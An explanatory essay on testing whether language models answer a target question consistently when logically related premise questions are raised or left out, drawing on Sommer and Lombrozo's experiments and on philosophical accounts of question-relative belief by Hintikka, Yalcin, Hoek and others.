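# Consistency of language model answers when entailed questions are raised or left out

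## What it means to raise an entailed question

A language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, may answer a question differently when the conversation also contains logically related questions than when the question is asked alone. People do the same. Someone asked only "Do whales have hair?" may well say no, but can hardly say no after answering yes to "Do all mammals have hair?" and "Are whales mammals?" In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo asked some people these three questions in one order and others in the reverse order, and a tester can do the same with a language model.

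This matters in practice because researchers often try to find out what a model believes by checking whether its answers agree with one another. If a model's answer changes from no to yes after two questions that supplied no facts, the researcher has to decide which answer, if either, shows what the model believes.

In this example, "Do whales have hair?" is the *target question*, the one whose answer the tester compares across prompts. The other two are *premise questions*, because their answers can together settle the target. Once a respondent says yes to both, the target becomes an *entailed question*, one whose answer follows from the answers already given. To *raise* a question is to put it in the prompt before or alongside the target, with or without an answer.

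A set of one or more statements *entails* another statement if that statement must be true whenever the whole set is true. For example, "all mammals have hair" and "whales are mammals" entail "whales have hair". If a respondent is asked whether each of these three statements is true, there are eight possible patterns of yes-or-no answers, and the entailment rules out only one: yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A respondent who gives that pattern is *inconsistent*, but logic doesn't determine which answer they should change. They could accept that whales have hair or decide that some mammals have none, so treating the third question as the target is the tester's design choice.

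*Closure* is a stronger requirement than consistency. A person's beliefs are closed if the person also believes whatever follows from them. If a respondent says yes to two propositions and "I don't know" to a third that follows from them, the answers don't contradict each other, but the respondent's beliefs are not closed. Sommer and Lombrozo regard this pattern as inconsistent too, although they left it out of their count as a precaution, but it is more exact to call it a failure of closure.

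People often fail to believe what follows from their beliefs. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek describes a man, Joe, who believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs but has never worked out that it holds 156 eggs. Here Joe has not drawn a consequence of a single belief. In the whale case, neither premise entails the conclusion alone, so the respondent has to combine two beliefs. Hoek gives an example of this too, in which Joe knows that he must go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday, but has not connected the two. When the question of his Wednesday evening comes up, he checks his diary, finds the evening free, and believes that it is. His beliefs now contradict each other, because he answered the question from his diary instead of from what he already knew about the party. Someone who thinks of a whale's smooth skin and answers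 that whales have no hair has done much the same.

### One answer entailing another, and one question settling another

Philosophers and linguists also speak of entailment between questions, and the two uses of the word are easy to confuse. In *Partitioning Logical Space*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990) define a question Q as entailing a question R if, in every possible situation, any proposition that gives a true answer to Q also gives a true answer to R. Their example is "Who walks in the garden?", which entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?" because a full answer to the first question settles whether Mary does. Similarly, any date given in answer to "What is the date?" also answers "What is the month?"

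The whale questions are not related in this way, because only one of the four possible pairs of yes-or-no answers to the premise questions, yes to both, settles the target question. If some mammals have no hair, whales may or may not be among them, and if whales were not mammals, they could still have hair. The entailment holds between particular answers, so it does not constrain a respondent who answers no to either premise question.

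Whether one question entails another can depend on background facts. In *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, Shan and ten Cate describe a version of question entailment that holds relative to facts that everyone in the conversation takes for granted. If everybody knows that all the invited guests, and nobody else, are going to a party, then answering either "Who got invited?" or "Who is going?" also answers the other. The whale example works the same way if "Do all mammals have hair?" is changed to "Which mammals have hair?" and everyone takes it for granted that whales are mammals. Any complete answer to the new question then settles whether whales have hair.

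This difference determines which answers a tester can count. A complete answer to the date question always fixes the month, so the tester can count every respondent who names a date. In the whale case, the constraint applies only to respondents who said yes twice, so the number of cases depends on what respondents say. A *violation rate*, the share of answers that break a logical constraint among the cases where it applies, therefore has a different denominator in the two designs.

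An answer about the date settles the month, but an answer about the month only limits the date. A respondent who says that it is March cannot consistently add that it is the 13th of April, but could still give any date in March. Hoek describes the question of the month as part of the question of the date, because nobody can resolve the date completely without resolving the month. This description draws on a theory that treats a question as a division of the possibilities into cells, one for each complete answer.

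### How an answer depends on the prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. An answer is therefore a sample from a probability distribution that depends on the whole prompt. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a model's stated belief as a response *y* to a question *x*, drawn from p(*y* | *x*). They define a shift of belief as the change from p(*y* | *x*, ∅), where nothing precedes the question, to p(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *c* is the accumulated context.

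Earlier turns of a conversation, including the model's own answers, belong to *c*, because the model receives them again as text each time it produces a reply. A *fresh context* is a new conversation in which the model sees no earlier question or answer from the test. If a product carries notes over from past conversations, the tester also has to switch that feature off, because the notes could include those questions or answers.

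The content of *c* can change a model's answers a great deal. Geng and colleagues measured a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety queries, and a 27.2% shift in those of xAI's Grok 4 on political questions after it had read texts at length. Those contexts were full of arguments and information. A bare premise question contains neither, so these figures don't establish whether asking one would change a model's answers.

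A tester can estimate the distribution of a model's answers by asking the same question in many fresh contexts and counting the answers, or can read off the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens such as "Yes" and "No". Either method is better than comparing single answers, which can differ by chance. Suppose a model answers yes to the whale question with probability 0.6. Two fresh contexts with exactly the same prompt will then give different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, even though the tester has raised no entailed question. Changed answers are evidence of an effect only if they occur more often than this.

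Reading token probabilities avoids the noise of sampling, but it works best when the model answers at once. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the probability of "Yes" at the end then holds only for that reasoning. The reasoning can also bring in premise questions that the tester left out. For example, a model that gets only the whale question may write "whales are mammals, and mammals have hair" before it answers.

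### Four ways to treat a related question

Here *x* stands for the target question, *q* for the premise questions, *a* for the model's answers to them, *s* for a statement the tester supplies, and *y* for the answer to the target question. A prompt can treat the premise questions in four ways.

| Treatment | What the model has before it | Distribution of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit them | "Do whales have hair?" | p(*y* \| *x*) |
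| Pose them unanswered | Both premise questions and the whale question, with an instruction to answer only the last | p(*y* \| *q*, *x*) |
| Let the model answer them first | Both premise questions, the model's own answers, then the whale question | p(*y* \| *q*, *a*, *x*) |
| State an answer | "All mammals have hair, and whales are mammals. Do whales have hair?" | p(*y* \| *s*, *x*) |

Posing a question without an answer adds a topic to the context but ideally no information. If the target answer still changes, the mention of mammals has presumably led the model to use something it had already stored. Letting the model answer first adds its own words to the context, and it may then tend to agree with what is already there, right or wrong. This tendency is called *commitment*. A change in the target answer may then come from the inference, from commitment or from both. Stating an answer lets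 the tester choose the content. The tester can even state a falsehood, such as that whales are fish, to see whether the model reasons from the statement or from what it learned in training.

The second treatment is hard to apply cleanly. If a message contains three questions and no instruction, the model will usually answer all three in order. Its answers about mammals are then already part of the text when it reaches the question about whales, even though the prompt was meant to leave the mammal questions unanswered.

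Some arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows what a tester compares. Say that a model answers yes to the whale question in 40% of fresh contexts. When it gets the premise questions first, it says yes to both in 90% of conversations and then says yes to the target in 95% of those. In the remaining 10% it says yes to the target at the old rate of 40%. Overall it now says yes with probability

Σₐ p(*a* | *q*) p(*y* | *q*, *a*, *x*) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895,

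against 0.40 before. If a respondent's answers to all the questions came from one fixed joint distribution, the two figures would have to be equal, by the law of total probability: averaging over the answers to the premise questions would give back the original rate. Nothing forces a language model to obey this. The prompt with the premise questions and the prompt without them are different texts, and the model computes a separate distribution for each.

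A question can convey information even if nobody answers it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if it can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. Likewise, "What colour is the hair of whales?" presupposes that whales have hair, so a tester who raised it before the target question would give the answer away.

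A raised question may also change what the respondent takes the target to mean. Sommer and Lombrozo give the example of asking "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks considered ducks?" Many people will answer yes, no and yes, which looks like a contradiction. But a person who hears the first question probably thinks of species of ducks, and the mention of males introduces a distinction they had not thought was at issue. If they then withdraw the first yes, they have changed how they read the question, possibly without changing their beliefs about ducks.

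### Paraphrase sensitivity

Models also change their answers when only the wording changes. This *paraphrase sensitivity* needs a different test, because rewording raises no new question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains. In the medical domain, the question was whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. Models had to give a numerical probability in response to some prompts, and a rating on a scale or a decision in response to others. Some decision prompts were equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility, such as acting above a probability of 33%, counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or taking a bet at 2:1 odds. A model that accepts one of these and refuses another is reacting to the framing. All sixteen prompts about a patient concern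 the same unknown fact, and none raises a further question that would help to settle it.

Some questions are hard to classify. "Is there hair on whales?" only rewords the target. "Do whales, being mammals, have hair?" looks like a rewording too, but it states an answer to one of the premise questions, so it belongs in the last row of the table. Negation can also cause mistakes. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that "Who of John, Bill and Mary will go to the party?" and "Who of them will not go?" have the same answerhood conditions, because any complete answer to one also completely answers the other. But the short reply "John and Mary" has opposite meanings depending on which question it answers, so a tester who compared only the short replies would mistake a contradiction for agreement.

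### Belief and quasi-belief

"Belief" is a convenient name for whatever such tests aim to measure, and using it leaves open whether language models believe anything. Geng and colleagues measure what models state and do, and note that this need not match anything internal, just as it need not in people.

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers the term *quasi-belief* for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme of interpretation, as that of a believer. The term leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are also genuine beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophy cannot put that question off forever. By the same standard ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and to Congdon the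 difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like one of degree. The objection is fair against a theory of mind, but it matters less when the term is used to describe an experiment, where the aim is to describe which beliefs a model's answers fit without first settling what a mind is.

Inconsistent answers count against attributing quasi-beliefs to a system, because they make it harder to interpret as a believer. Chalmers grants that models may lack quasi-beliefs in domains where their answers are too inconsistent, but he thinks enough of a consistent core remains elsewhere for models to have some quasi-beliefs.

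Whether conflicting answers show an inconsistent believer depends on what holds the beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes several candidates for what a user talks to, including the model itself and a "thread" that exists only within one conversation's memory and context (recounted in Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026, *From cacophony to hierarchy*). If the quasi-beliefs belong to the model, then a no about whales in one fresh context and two yeses about mammals in others make that model an inconsistent believer. If they belong to threads, each fresh context has its own believer, and the conflict resembles a disagreement between separate people. Smolin and Wilder lean some way towards attributing beliefs to something narrower than the model. They let models reason, split the run into several continuations and compared the beliefs that each continuation expressed. The beliefs had changed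 enough during the reasoning that, in some circumstances, it is useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from those of the base model.

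## Belief as an answer to a question

Suppose a model denies in one fresh context that whales have hair, but accepts in others that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals. Chalmers's notion of a thread allows one explanation, that the conflicting answers come from different believers. Several philosophers instead divide a single believer's beliefs by question. On their view, a person believes that whales have hair only as an answer to some particular question, and can have an answer to one question while lacking an answer to another that the same facts would settle. A respondent who changes their answer after being asked about a premise may therefore be reasoning rather than malfunctioning.

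### Why the standard model makes everyone logically omniscient

These philosophers are reacting to a model of belief that Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. A *possible world* is a complete way that things might be. Hintikka's model represents everything a person believes with a single set, *B*, of the possible worlds where all their beliefs are true. The person believes a proposition *p* if *p* is true at every world in *B*. If *p* also stands for the set of worlds where it is true, the condition is *B* ⊆ *p*.

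It follows that belief is closed under entailment. If *p* entails *q*, every world where *p* is true is a world where *q* is true, so *p* ⊆ *q*. Then *B* ⊆ *p* gives *B* ⊆ *q*, and whoever believes *p* believes *q*. The same holds for several premises, because if *B* lies inside both *p* and *r*, it lies inside their overlap, and so inside anything they jointly entail. Anyone who believes that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals therefore believes that whales have hair, before anybody asks. Philosophers call this result *logical omniscience*. It covers mathematics too, because a mathematical truth holds at every possible world, including every world in *B*. Hoek points out in *Questions in Action* (2022) that people like this would never buy a calculator and could solve a Rubik's cube by looking at it.

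Hintikka's model is still used because it also gets a good deal right. *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, mentions a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. The driver surely believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, although the thought never crossed their mind. Hintikka's model easily accounts for this belief, which would be hard to explain with a model that stored beliefs as a list of sentences.

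Hoek argues that one obvious repair, keeping the possible worlds and dropping closure, achieves little because the usual view of how belief guides action brings closure back. On that view, someone who believes *p* never chooses an option if another is better at every world where *p* is true. Let *p* entail *q*, and let option *a* be better than option *b* wherever *q* is true. Since *q* is true wherever *p* is, *a* is also better than *b* wherever *p* is true. Someone who believes *p* will therefore already avoid *b*, and will behave in every respect as if they believed *q*.

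Real people don't behave like this. In one of Hoek's examples, Mandy, a criminology student, guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. When asked about Detroit, she says that Detroit alone had over 200, so Michigan must have had many more. She already had the Detroit figure when she made her guess but didn't use it. Hoek takes the example from an experiment by Kahneman and Frederick, in which one group of Arizona students estimated the number of murders in Detroit, with a median of 200, and another group estimated the number in Michigan, with a median of 100. Since different students answered the two questions, the figures don't show that any one student held both beliefs, but the medians would be hard to explain if everyone who thought about Michigan had also thought about Detroit.

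### Questions as partitions

Making belief relative to questions requires defining a question. A question is usually defined as a *partition* of the possible worlds, which is a division into cells that do not overlap and together include every world. Two worlds share a cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. "Do whales have hair?" has two cells, and "What is the month?" has twelve. A union of several cells, such as "March or April", is a partial answer. One question is *part of* another if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. For example, "What is the month?" is part of "What is the date?" because each month is a union of dates.

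Seth Yalcin used partitions to build a question-relative version of Hintikka's model. Mandelkern's course handout *Mind & Language* (2026) gives the definition. For a person *S* and a question *Q*, let *B*(*S*, *Q*) be the set of cells of *Q* that *S* leaves open. *S* believes *p* relative to *Q* if *p* is true throughout those cells. *B*(*S*, *Q*) may be undefined for some questions because *S* has no view on them. Yalcin compares this to a thermostat, in a passage quoted in Teague's *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*. A thermostat has different states for different room temperatures but none for different kinds of weather in Topeka, so it can register an answer only to the question about room temperature.

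In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, an absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. Does the detective believe that the chauffeur is innocent? On Yalcin's account, the detective has settled the question with the cells "butler" and "not the butler", but not the question with the cells "butler", "chauffeur" and "neither". If somebody mentions the chauffeur, the detective moves to the finer question and may become less sure about the butler without learning any new facts. So raising a question can make someone less sure of an earlier answer, as well as prompt a new one.

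Hoek notes that Yalcin sets no rules for how a person's views on different questions must fit together. Someone could believe that it is the 13th of March in answer to "What is the date?" and have no belief in answer to "What is the month?" The lack of such rules makes the account hard to refute, but it also means that an observer who knows one of a person's answers can infer very little about the others.

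### Hoek's conditions

Hoek keeps the partitions and adds rules. The content of a belief is a pair of a question *Q* and an answer *A* to it, written *A*^*Q*. A person's beliefs must meet two closure conditions:

- **Closure under parthood.** If someone believes *A*^*Q*, *R* is part of *Q*, and *A* entails an answer *B* to *R*, then they believe *B*^*R*.
- **Partial closure under conjunction.** If someone believes *A*^*Q* and *B*^*R*, and *R* is part of *Q*, then they believe *A* and *B* together in answer to *Q*.

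Hoek also rules out belief in a contradiction, an answer that is true at no world. Under the parthood condition, someone who believes that the date is the 13th of March also believes that the month is March. The conjunction condition works in the other direction. If someone is asked for the day of the month and is sure it is the 20th, they can't be undecided between the 20th and the 21st of April when asked for the full date.

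Hoek derives these rules from a link between belief and action. A choice *raises* a question if every complete answer to the question fixes how well each option would turn out. To believe *A*^*Q* is to be disposed to act on *A* in choices that raise *Q*. A choice whose outcome depends only on the month raises both the question of the month and the question of the date, because an answer to either one fixes how well each option would turn out. The disposition that goes with a belief about the date therefore already covers every such choice.

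That rule doesn't apply to questions that share no part. Neither the number of murders in Detroit nor the number in Michigan determines the other, so Mandy can believe that Detroit had over 200 and have no firm belief about Michigan. She can even contradict herself. In a second version of the story, somebody tells her that Michigan had only 120 murders, and she accepts it and repeats it to a friend. She will now answer 120 when asked about Michigan and over 200 when asked about Detroit. Hoek's account permits this as long as she never puts the two together.

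### Deduction as posing a question

On this account, deduction consists of putting the two together. To *pose* a question, in Hoek's sense, is to form a view on it, even if only the trivial view that some answer is true. That view contains no information, but once a person has it, the closure conditions add whatever the person believes about the question's parts.

The whale example shows why asking three questions in a row can matter. None of the three is part of another, so Hoek's conditions allow a person to answer yes, yes and no when they consider each by itself. The target question is not part of the two premise questions combined either, because only a yes to both settles it. The respondent has to consider all three questions as one. That larger question has seven cells, the eight patterns of answers minus the impossible one. Under the conjunction condition, both yeses apply to the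 larger question and leave only one cell, in which whales have hair. Under the parthood condition, the respondent then believes that whales have hair in answer to the target question. If the respondent was already convinced that whales have none, no cell is left, and the respondent has to give up one of the three beliefs.

A puzzle that Hoek takes from the psychologists Toplak and Stanovich shows the same thing with a question that nobody can answer. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In the survey, 86% of people replied that there wasn't enough information to tell. But the answer is yes, as you can see by asking whether Kate is married. If she is, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she isn't, Kate is an unmarried person looking at George, who is married.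 Asking about Kate adds no new fact, since her status stays unknown. Hoek adds that the students could all have taken this step if prompted. That's plausible, but the 86% figure comes from people who had no prompt, so it doesn't measure how much a prompt would help.

Hoek gives three reasons why people don't pose every question, even though posing questions is useful. A person may lack the concepts that a question requires. A question may be too big, as when a visitor knows several routes through a city but can't combine them into one map. Or the useful question may not occur to them, as with Kate. In this last case alone, a tester who raises the right question supplies most of what the respondent was missing.

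### Romeo's phone number

Hoek argues for tying beliefs to questions mainly through a story about Juliet. She comes home to a note saying that somebody who sounded upset had phoned. A smudge hides most of the caller's number, but she can read the last four digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's and goes to see him, but nobody opens the door. She runs to a phone booth, dials 212-529, and realises that she can't remember the last four digits.

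Juliet went to Romeo's house, which suggests she believes that his number ends in 6300, but she stopped dialling in the phone booth, which suggests she doesn't. Hoek explains this by saying that she faced two different questions. At home she could answer "Whose number ends in 6300?", but in the booth she couldn't answer "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" The two answers would be true in the same circumstances, but having one doesn't give her the other.

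Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, use this story to object to its author's account. Juliet dials the first six digits, so she apparently believes that the number starts with 212-529, as a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?" At home she also believed that it ends in 6300, in answer to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" This yes-or-no question is part of "What is Romeo's number?", because the full number settles it. By partial closure under conjunction, she must then believe that the number is 212-529-6300, in answer to the question she faces in the booth, so she should be able to dial it.

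It wouldn't help Hoek to insist that in the booth Juliet faces only the question of the last four digits, since that question also has "Does it end in 6300?" as a part. Hoek would have to deny that she has any view on the last four digits, even the trivial one. But someone who has just dialled six digits seems to have a view on the whole number, and if Juliet does, then by parthood she has at least a trivial view on each stretch of it.

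### The card number 107

The objection to the parthood condition is simpler and, I think most readers will agree, worse for Hoek.

Chip has memorised the three-digit security code on his bank card, which is 107. When a bank teller asks for it, he gives it without hesitation. He has never considered whether 107 is a prime number. The argument of Kipper and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Chip believes that the code is 107, in answer to "What is the code?"
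2. That the code is 107 entails that the code is prime, because 107 is prime at every possible world.
3. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so "Is the code prime?" is part of "What is the code?"
4. By closure under parthood, Chip believes that the code is prime, in answer to "Is the code prime?"

The third step causes the problem. There are a thousand possible codes, from 000 to 999, and 168 of them are prime. The cell "prime" is the union of those 168 cells, just as March is a union of 31 dates. By the same reasoning, Chip believes that his code is the 28th prime and that it is one of a pair of twin primes. Hoek's account avoids this result only if Chip's belief answers a narrower question that the teller didn't ask, "Is the code 107?", because a no to that question would leave open whether the code is prime.

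Hoek could accept the conclusion and say that Chip doesn't really believe that his code is 107 until he has worked all this out. Kipper and colleagues answer that hardly anybody would then believe anything in answer to a question with many possible answers, including the date. They consider three other replies:

- **Chip's ignorance is about language.** He believes that the code is prime but not that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. This is an odd thing to attribute to someone who understands the sentence, and a defender of Hintikka could use the same excuse. It also fails if Chip is deciding whether to switch to a prime code for security, because his choice then depends on numbers and not on sentences.
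- **Some worlds are impossible.** If the model includes worlds where the code is 107 and not prime, step 2 fails. But it would then also include worlds where it is the 5th of July and not July, so the month would no longer be part of the date, and the parthood condition would have nothing left to apply to.
- **Drop the closure conditions.** Hoek derived them from the link between belief and action, so giving up parthood means giving up that link. Kipper and colleagues do find a doubtful assumption in the derivation of the conjunction condition, which Hoek might be able to drop by itself.

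Yalcin's account does somewhat better here. It doesn't carry Chip's belief over to the separate question "Is the code prime?", so he can fail to answer that question. But "The code is prime" also partly answers "What is the code?", so Yalcin's definition makes Chip believe it relative to that question, as Kipper and colleagues object in their other paper. Neither account can describe someone who is unsure whether 107 itself is prime, because the answer is the same at every world and the question therefore has only one cell.

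Partitions represent what follows from an answer, but not how hard it is to work out. Anyone who knows the date can name the month, while finding out whether 107 is prime takes some division. Kipper and colleagues estimate that it takes about 133 bits to specify the position on a chess board and only one bit to say whether there is a forced checkmate. Yet a player can see the position at a glance, while even a strong player may be unable to tell whether there is a forced checkmate.

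They propose to replace questions with the broader notion of circumstances. A struck match lights only if there is oxygen, and a belief likewise shows itself only in suitable circumstances. These include the question a person faces, how much time they have, whether loud music is playing, and whether they must pick the code from a list or produce it unaided. What they can do also depends on the procedures they have for finding an answer. This proposal handles Chip and Juliet easily, but it excludes very little until somebody says which circumstances count as normal for which belief.

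### Missing concepts and inattention

Teague raises a different objection to parthood, starting with an example of Stalnaker's. In 1700 William III believed that England could avoid war with France, but it would be strange to say he believed that England could avoid nuclear war. Hoek and Yalcin can explain this, because he couldn't pose the question of nuclear war. But suppose he considers "Which kinds of war can England avoid?" and concludes that it can avoid them all. A complete answer to that question settles whether England can avoid nuclear war, so parthood still implies that he believes it can.

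A good reply, which Teague accepts as plausible, is that William's question covered only the kinds of war he had concepts for, such as land wars and naval wars, and that nuclear war was never among its answers.

The absent-minded detective is a harder case, because the detective knows what a chauffeur is. One could again limit the question's answers to the butler, the cook or someone else. Teague tests this reply by imagining that a sergeant reports alibis for both the butler and the cook. If the question had only those three answers, the report would answer it completely, with "someone else." Yet the detective can sensibly say, "I'm still wondering who did it." So the chauffeur must have been among the question's answers from the beginning, even though the detective had overlooked him.

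Teague's wider complaint is that the theory explains a gap in what someone believes by a gap in what they have considered. On this theory, the detective doesn't believe that the chauffeur is innocent because the detective never considered the chauffeur. But if considering a question is also a relation to a partition, then on the natural model, anyone who considers a question considers all its parts. Twenty Questions would then be trivial, since a player who wonders what the object is would already be wondering about every useful yes-or-no question.

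A defender can distinguish the question the detective is trying to answer from the coarser one that the detective's beliefs have answered so far. This protects the account of belief, but it doesn't explain why people overlook parts of a question they are investigating, and a tester who raises such a part is relying on their having overlooked it. Chip's case doesn't depend on any of this because, as Kipper and colleagues point out, he can have the concept of a prime number, be thinking about whether his code is prime, and still not know whether it is.

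### What each account predicts

Suppose a respondent sincerely and confidently answers related questions in separate contexts. The accounts disagree about which combinations of answers can express one unchanged set of beliefs.

| Answers | Hintikka | Yalcin | Hoek | Kipper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mammals have hair; whales are mammals; whales have no hair | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
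| The right date; the wrong month | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed, but unusual |
| The code is 107; the code is not prime | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |

They also differ over what should happen when the tester first omits the premise questions and then raises them. On Hintikka's model the answer should not change, because the respondent already believed the conclusion. If it does change, a defender of the model has to say that the respondent picked up new information or changed their mind. Yalcin and Hoek both expect a change if the raised questions lead the respondent to consider premises and conclusion together. Hoek also expects the change to last, so once Mandy has connected Detroit with Michigan, a new figure for Detroit should change her estimate for Michigan without further prompting. For Kipper and colleagues, raising a question is one of many changes in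 circumstances that might have this effect, as might giving the respondent more time or a list of options. Raising a question may also have no effect, since Chip still has to do the division when he is asked whether his code is prime.

The second row of the table gives the sharpest test of Hoek's account, which allows contradictions between answers to unrelated questions, but not a right date with a wrong month. Neither Hoek nor Kipper and colleagues run this test on language models. They argue from imagined cases and a few experiments on people. A tester could easily ask a model for the date of the first Moon landing in one fresh context and for the month in another. If the model reliably gave the 20th of July 1969 as the date and June as the month, its answers would not fit any set of beliefs that Hoek's conditions allow.

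The model would have to be confident, though, because a respondent who is guessing can give mismatched answers without being at fault. Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, describes an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. If one is drawn at random, a sensible person who is asked its colour guesses blue, but guesses that it isn't blue when asked whether it is, since 55 of the 100 marbles are some other colour. Jovićević counts both guesses as rational beliefs, each relative to its own question. Mandelkern discusses similar cases with lottery tickets, and says it is a serious question whether such answers just reflect a mistake about probabilities.

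The same thing can happen with dates. Suppose a respondent gives the 31st of March a probability of 0.2 and each of the first five days of April a probability of 0.16. The most likely date is the 31st of March, but the most likely month is April, at 0.8. Giving those two answers breaks Hoek's rule for settled beliefs, even though each is the best available guess. A tester can avoid the problem by counting only cases in which the model gives the same date in nearly every fresh context.

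## Why people hold beliefs that contradict each other

Most of the accounts above allow one person to hold contradictory beliefs, but philosophers defend these accounts mainly with imagined people such as Mandy and Chip. Sommer and Lombrozo looked for contradictory beliefs in real people, which, as far as they knew, nobody had done systematically. In one earlier experiment, people guessed twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States and gave different figures, but such guesses are hardly beliefs. Other researchers had found that people who agreed more strongly that Princess Diana was murdered also tended to agree more strongly that she faked her death, but later work traced nearly all of that correlation to people who rejected both theories.

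Sommer and Lombrozo therefore set three conditions. The same person must give the conflicting answers, with no chance to learn anything in between. The answers must plausibly be beliefs rather than guesses. The person must also acknowledge the conflict, which helps exclude people who misread a question.

### The same three questions in two orders

In Study 1, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three questions, called triplets. One was the whale triplet. Another asked in what month the US presidential vote is certified, on what date in 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol, and what official event was going on at the time. Someone who remembers that the crowd interrupted the certification on 6 January can work out that the answer to the first question is "January", but may not think to do so.

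Some people got the target question first, which Sommer and Lombrozo call the opaque order. The others got it last, after both premise questions (the transparent order). Every question was multiple choice and included "I don't know" to discourage guessing. Anyone who chose that option for any of the three questions counted as consistent.

| | Target question first | Target question last |
|---|---|---|
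| Inconsistent answers | 20.5% | 8% |
| Consistent and all correct | 27% | 39% |
| Consistent but partly wrong, or with an "I don't know" | about 53% | 53% |
| Chose to revise an answer afterwards | 23% | 10.7% |

The third row, which is 100% minus the first two, hardly differs between the orders. Asking the premise questions first cut inconsistent answers by about 12 percentage points and increased fully correct ones by about as much. Different people took each order, so the figures can't show how any one person's answers would have changed. But the simplest reading is that the premise questions led people who would have contradicted themselves to the right answer rather than to a consistent mistake.

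A wish to look consistent can't by itself explain the difference between the two question orders, because it would apply in both. Someone who has just said that whales have no hair can stay consistent by denying that all mammals have it. But the need to do so is probably harder to notice, because they have to recognise their own earlier answer as a counterexample to a familiar rule. When the whale question comes last, they only have to apply a rule they have just accepted.

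Afterwards everyone saw their three questions and answers together and could say which answers, if any, they wanted to change. In the study's regression, people whose answers were inconsistent had about seven times the odds of revising. Of the 83 people who revised, 58 picked an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency, which Sommer and Lombrozo point out is well above half. But half is too low a benchmark. In the whale triplet, changing any one of the three answers (yes, yes and no) removes the contradiction, so an inconsistent respondent who changed one at random would always pick a responsible answer. The decision to revise is therefore better evidence than the choice of what to revise.

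People don't always change their minds when they notice that their beliefs conflict. *A Patchier Picture Still* recounts studies, collected by the philosopher Bortolotti, in which participants kept conflicting attitudes even after researchers had debriefed them. Bortolotti also describes a man who wears a lucky charm while believing that objects have no special power to bring luck. People presumably find it easier to change their minds when less is at stake, as with facts about whales.

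### Changed beliefs or changed readings

Study 2 addressed the possibility that people's beliefs had been consistent and only their interpretation of the questions had changed. Each of the 274 participants answered one accessibility triplet, the kind used in Study 1, and one ambiguity triplet. The duck questions are an ambiguity triplet because mentioning males changes what "all ducks" seems to mean. The target question always came first.

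Participants again saw their answers together and decided whether to revise, but this time they also chose a reason. Those who revised could say that their reading of the question had changed, or that it had stayed the same but they now thought their answer was wrong. Those who did not revise could say that their answers were inconsistent but they weren't sure what to do about it, or that every answer was correct on some reading.

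| | Accessibility triplets | Ambiguity triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of those, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of those, blamed the reading of the question | 56% | 87% |
| Of those, gave another reason | 2% | 5% |

The difference in blame suggests that the accessibility triplets expose something besides shifting interpretations. Still, more than half of the people who contradicted themselves on those triplets blamed the question. Some may have been saving face. People are also poor at explaining their own answers. *The Fragmentation of Belief*, by Bendaña and Mandelbaum, describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes then showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. Most didn't notice and went on to justify a choice they hadn't made.

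But some of the people who blamed the question may have been right. Psychologists have found that people tend to accept "All ducks lay eggs" because they hear it as a claim about ducks in general. People may hear "Do all mammals have hair?" the same way, and someone who does can say yes and still think of whales as an exception. The Capitol questions can't be read that way. Sommer and Lombrozo give only pooled rates, so a reader can't compare the two triplets.

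Sommer and Lombrozo's most cautious estimate, which they call highly conservative for their sample, counts only people who gave inconsistent answers to an accessibility triplet, chose to revise, and blamed their own answers. These people made up 8% of the participants in Study 2, or about 22 people. The figure doesn't estimate how much of what people believe is contradictory, because Sommer and Lombrozo wrote the triplets to bring out contradictions and each person answered only one accessibility triplet.

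### The cost of checking everything

According to Sommer and Lombrozo, Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer (2023) hold that inconsistency is the default and consistency is what needs explaining. Psychologists have often assumed the reverse, treating consistency as the normal state of a mind and looking for special causes when it fails, such as a motive to protect a comforting belief.

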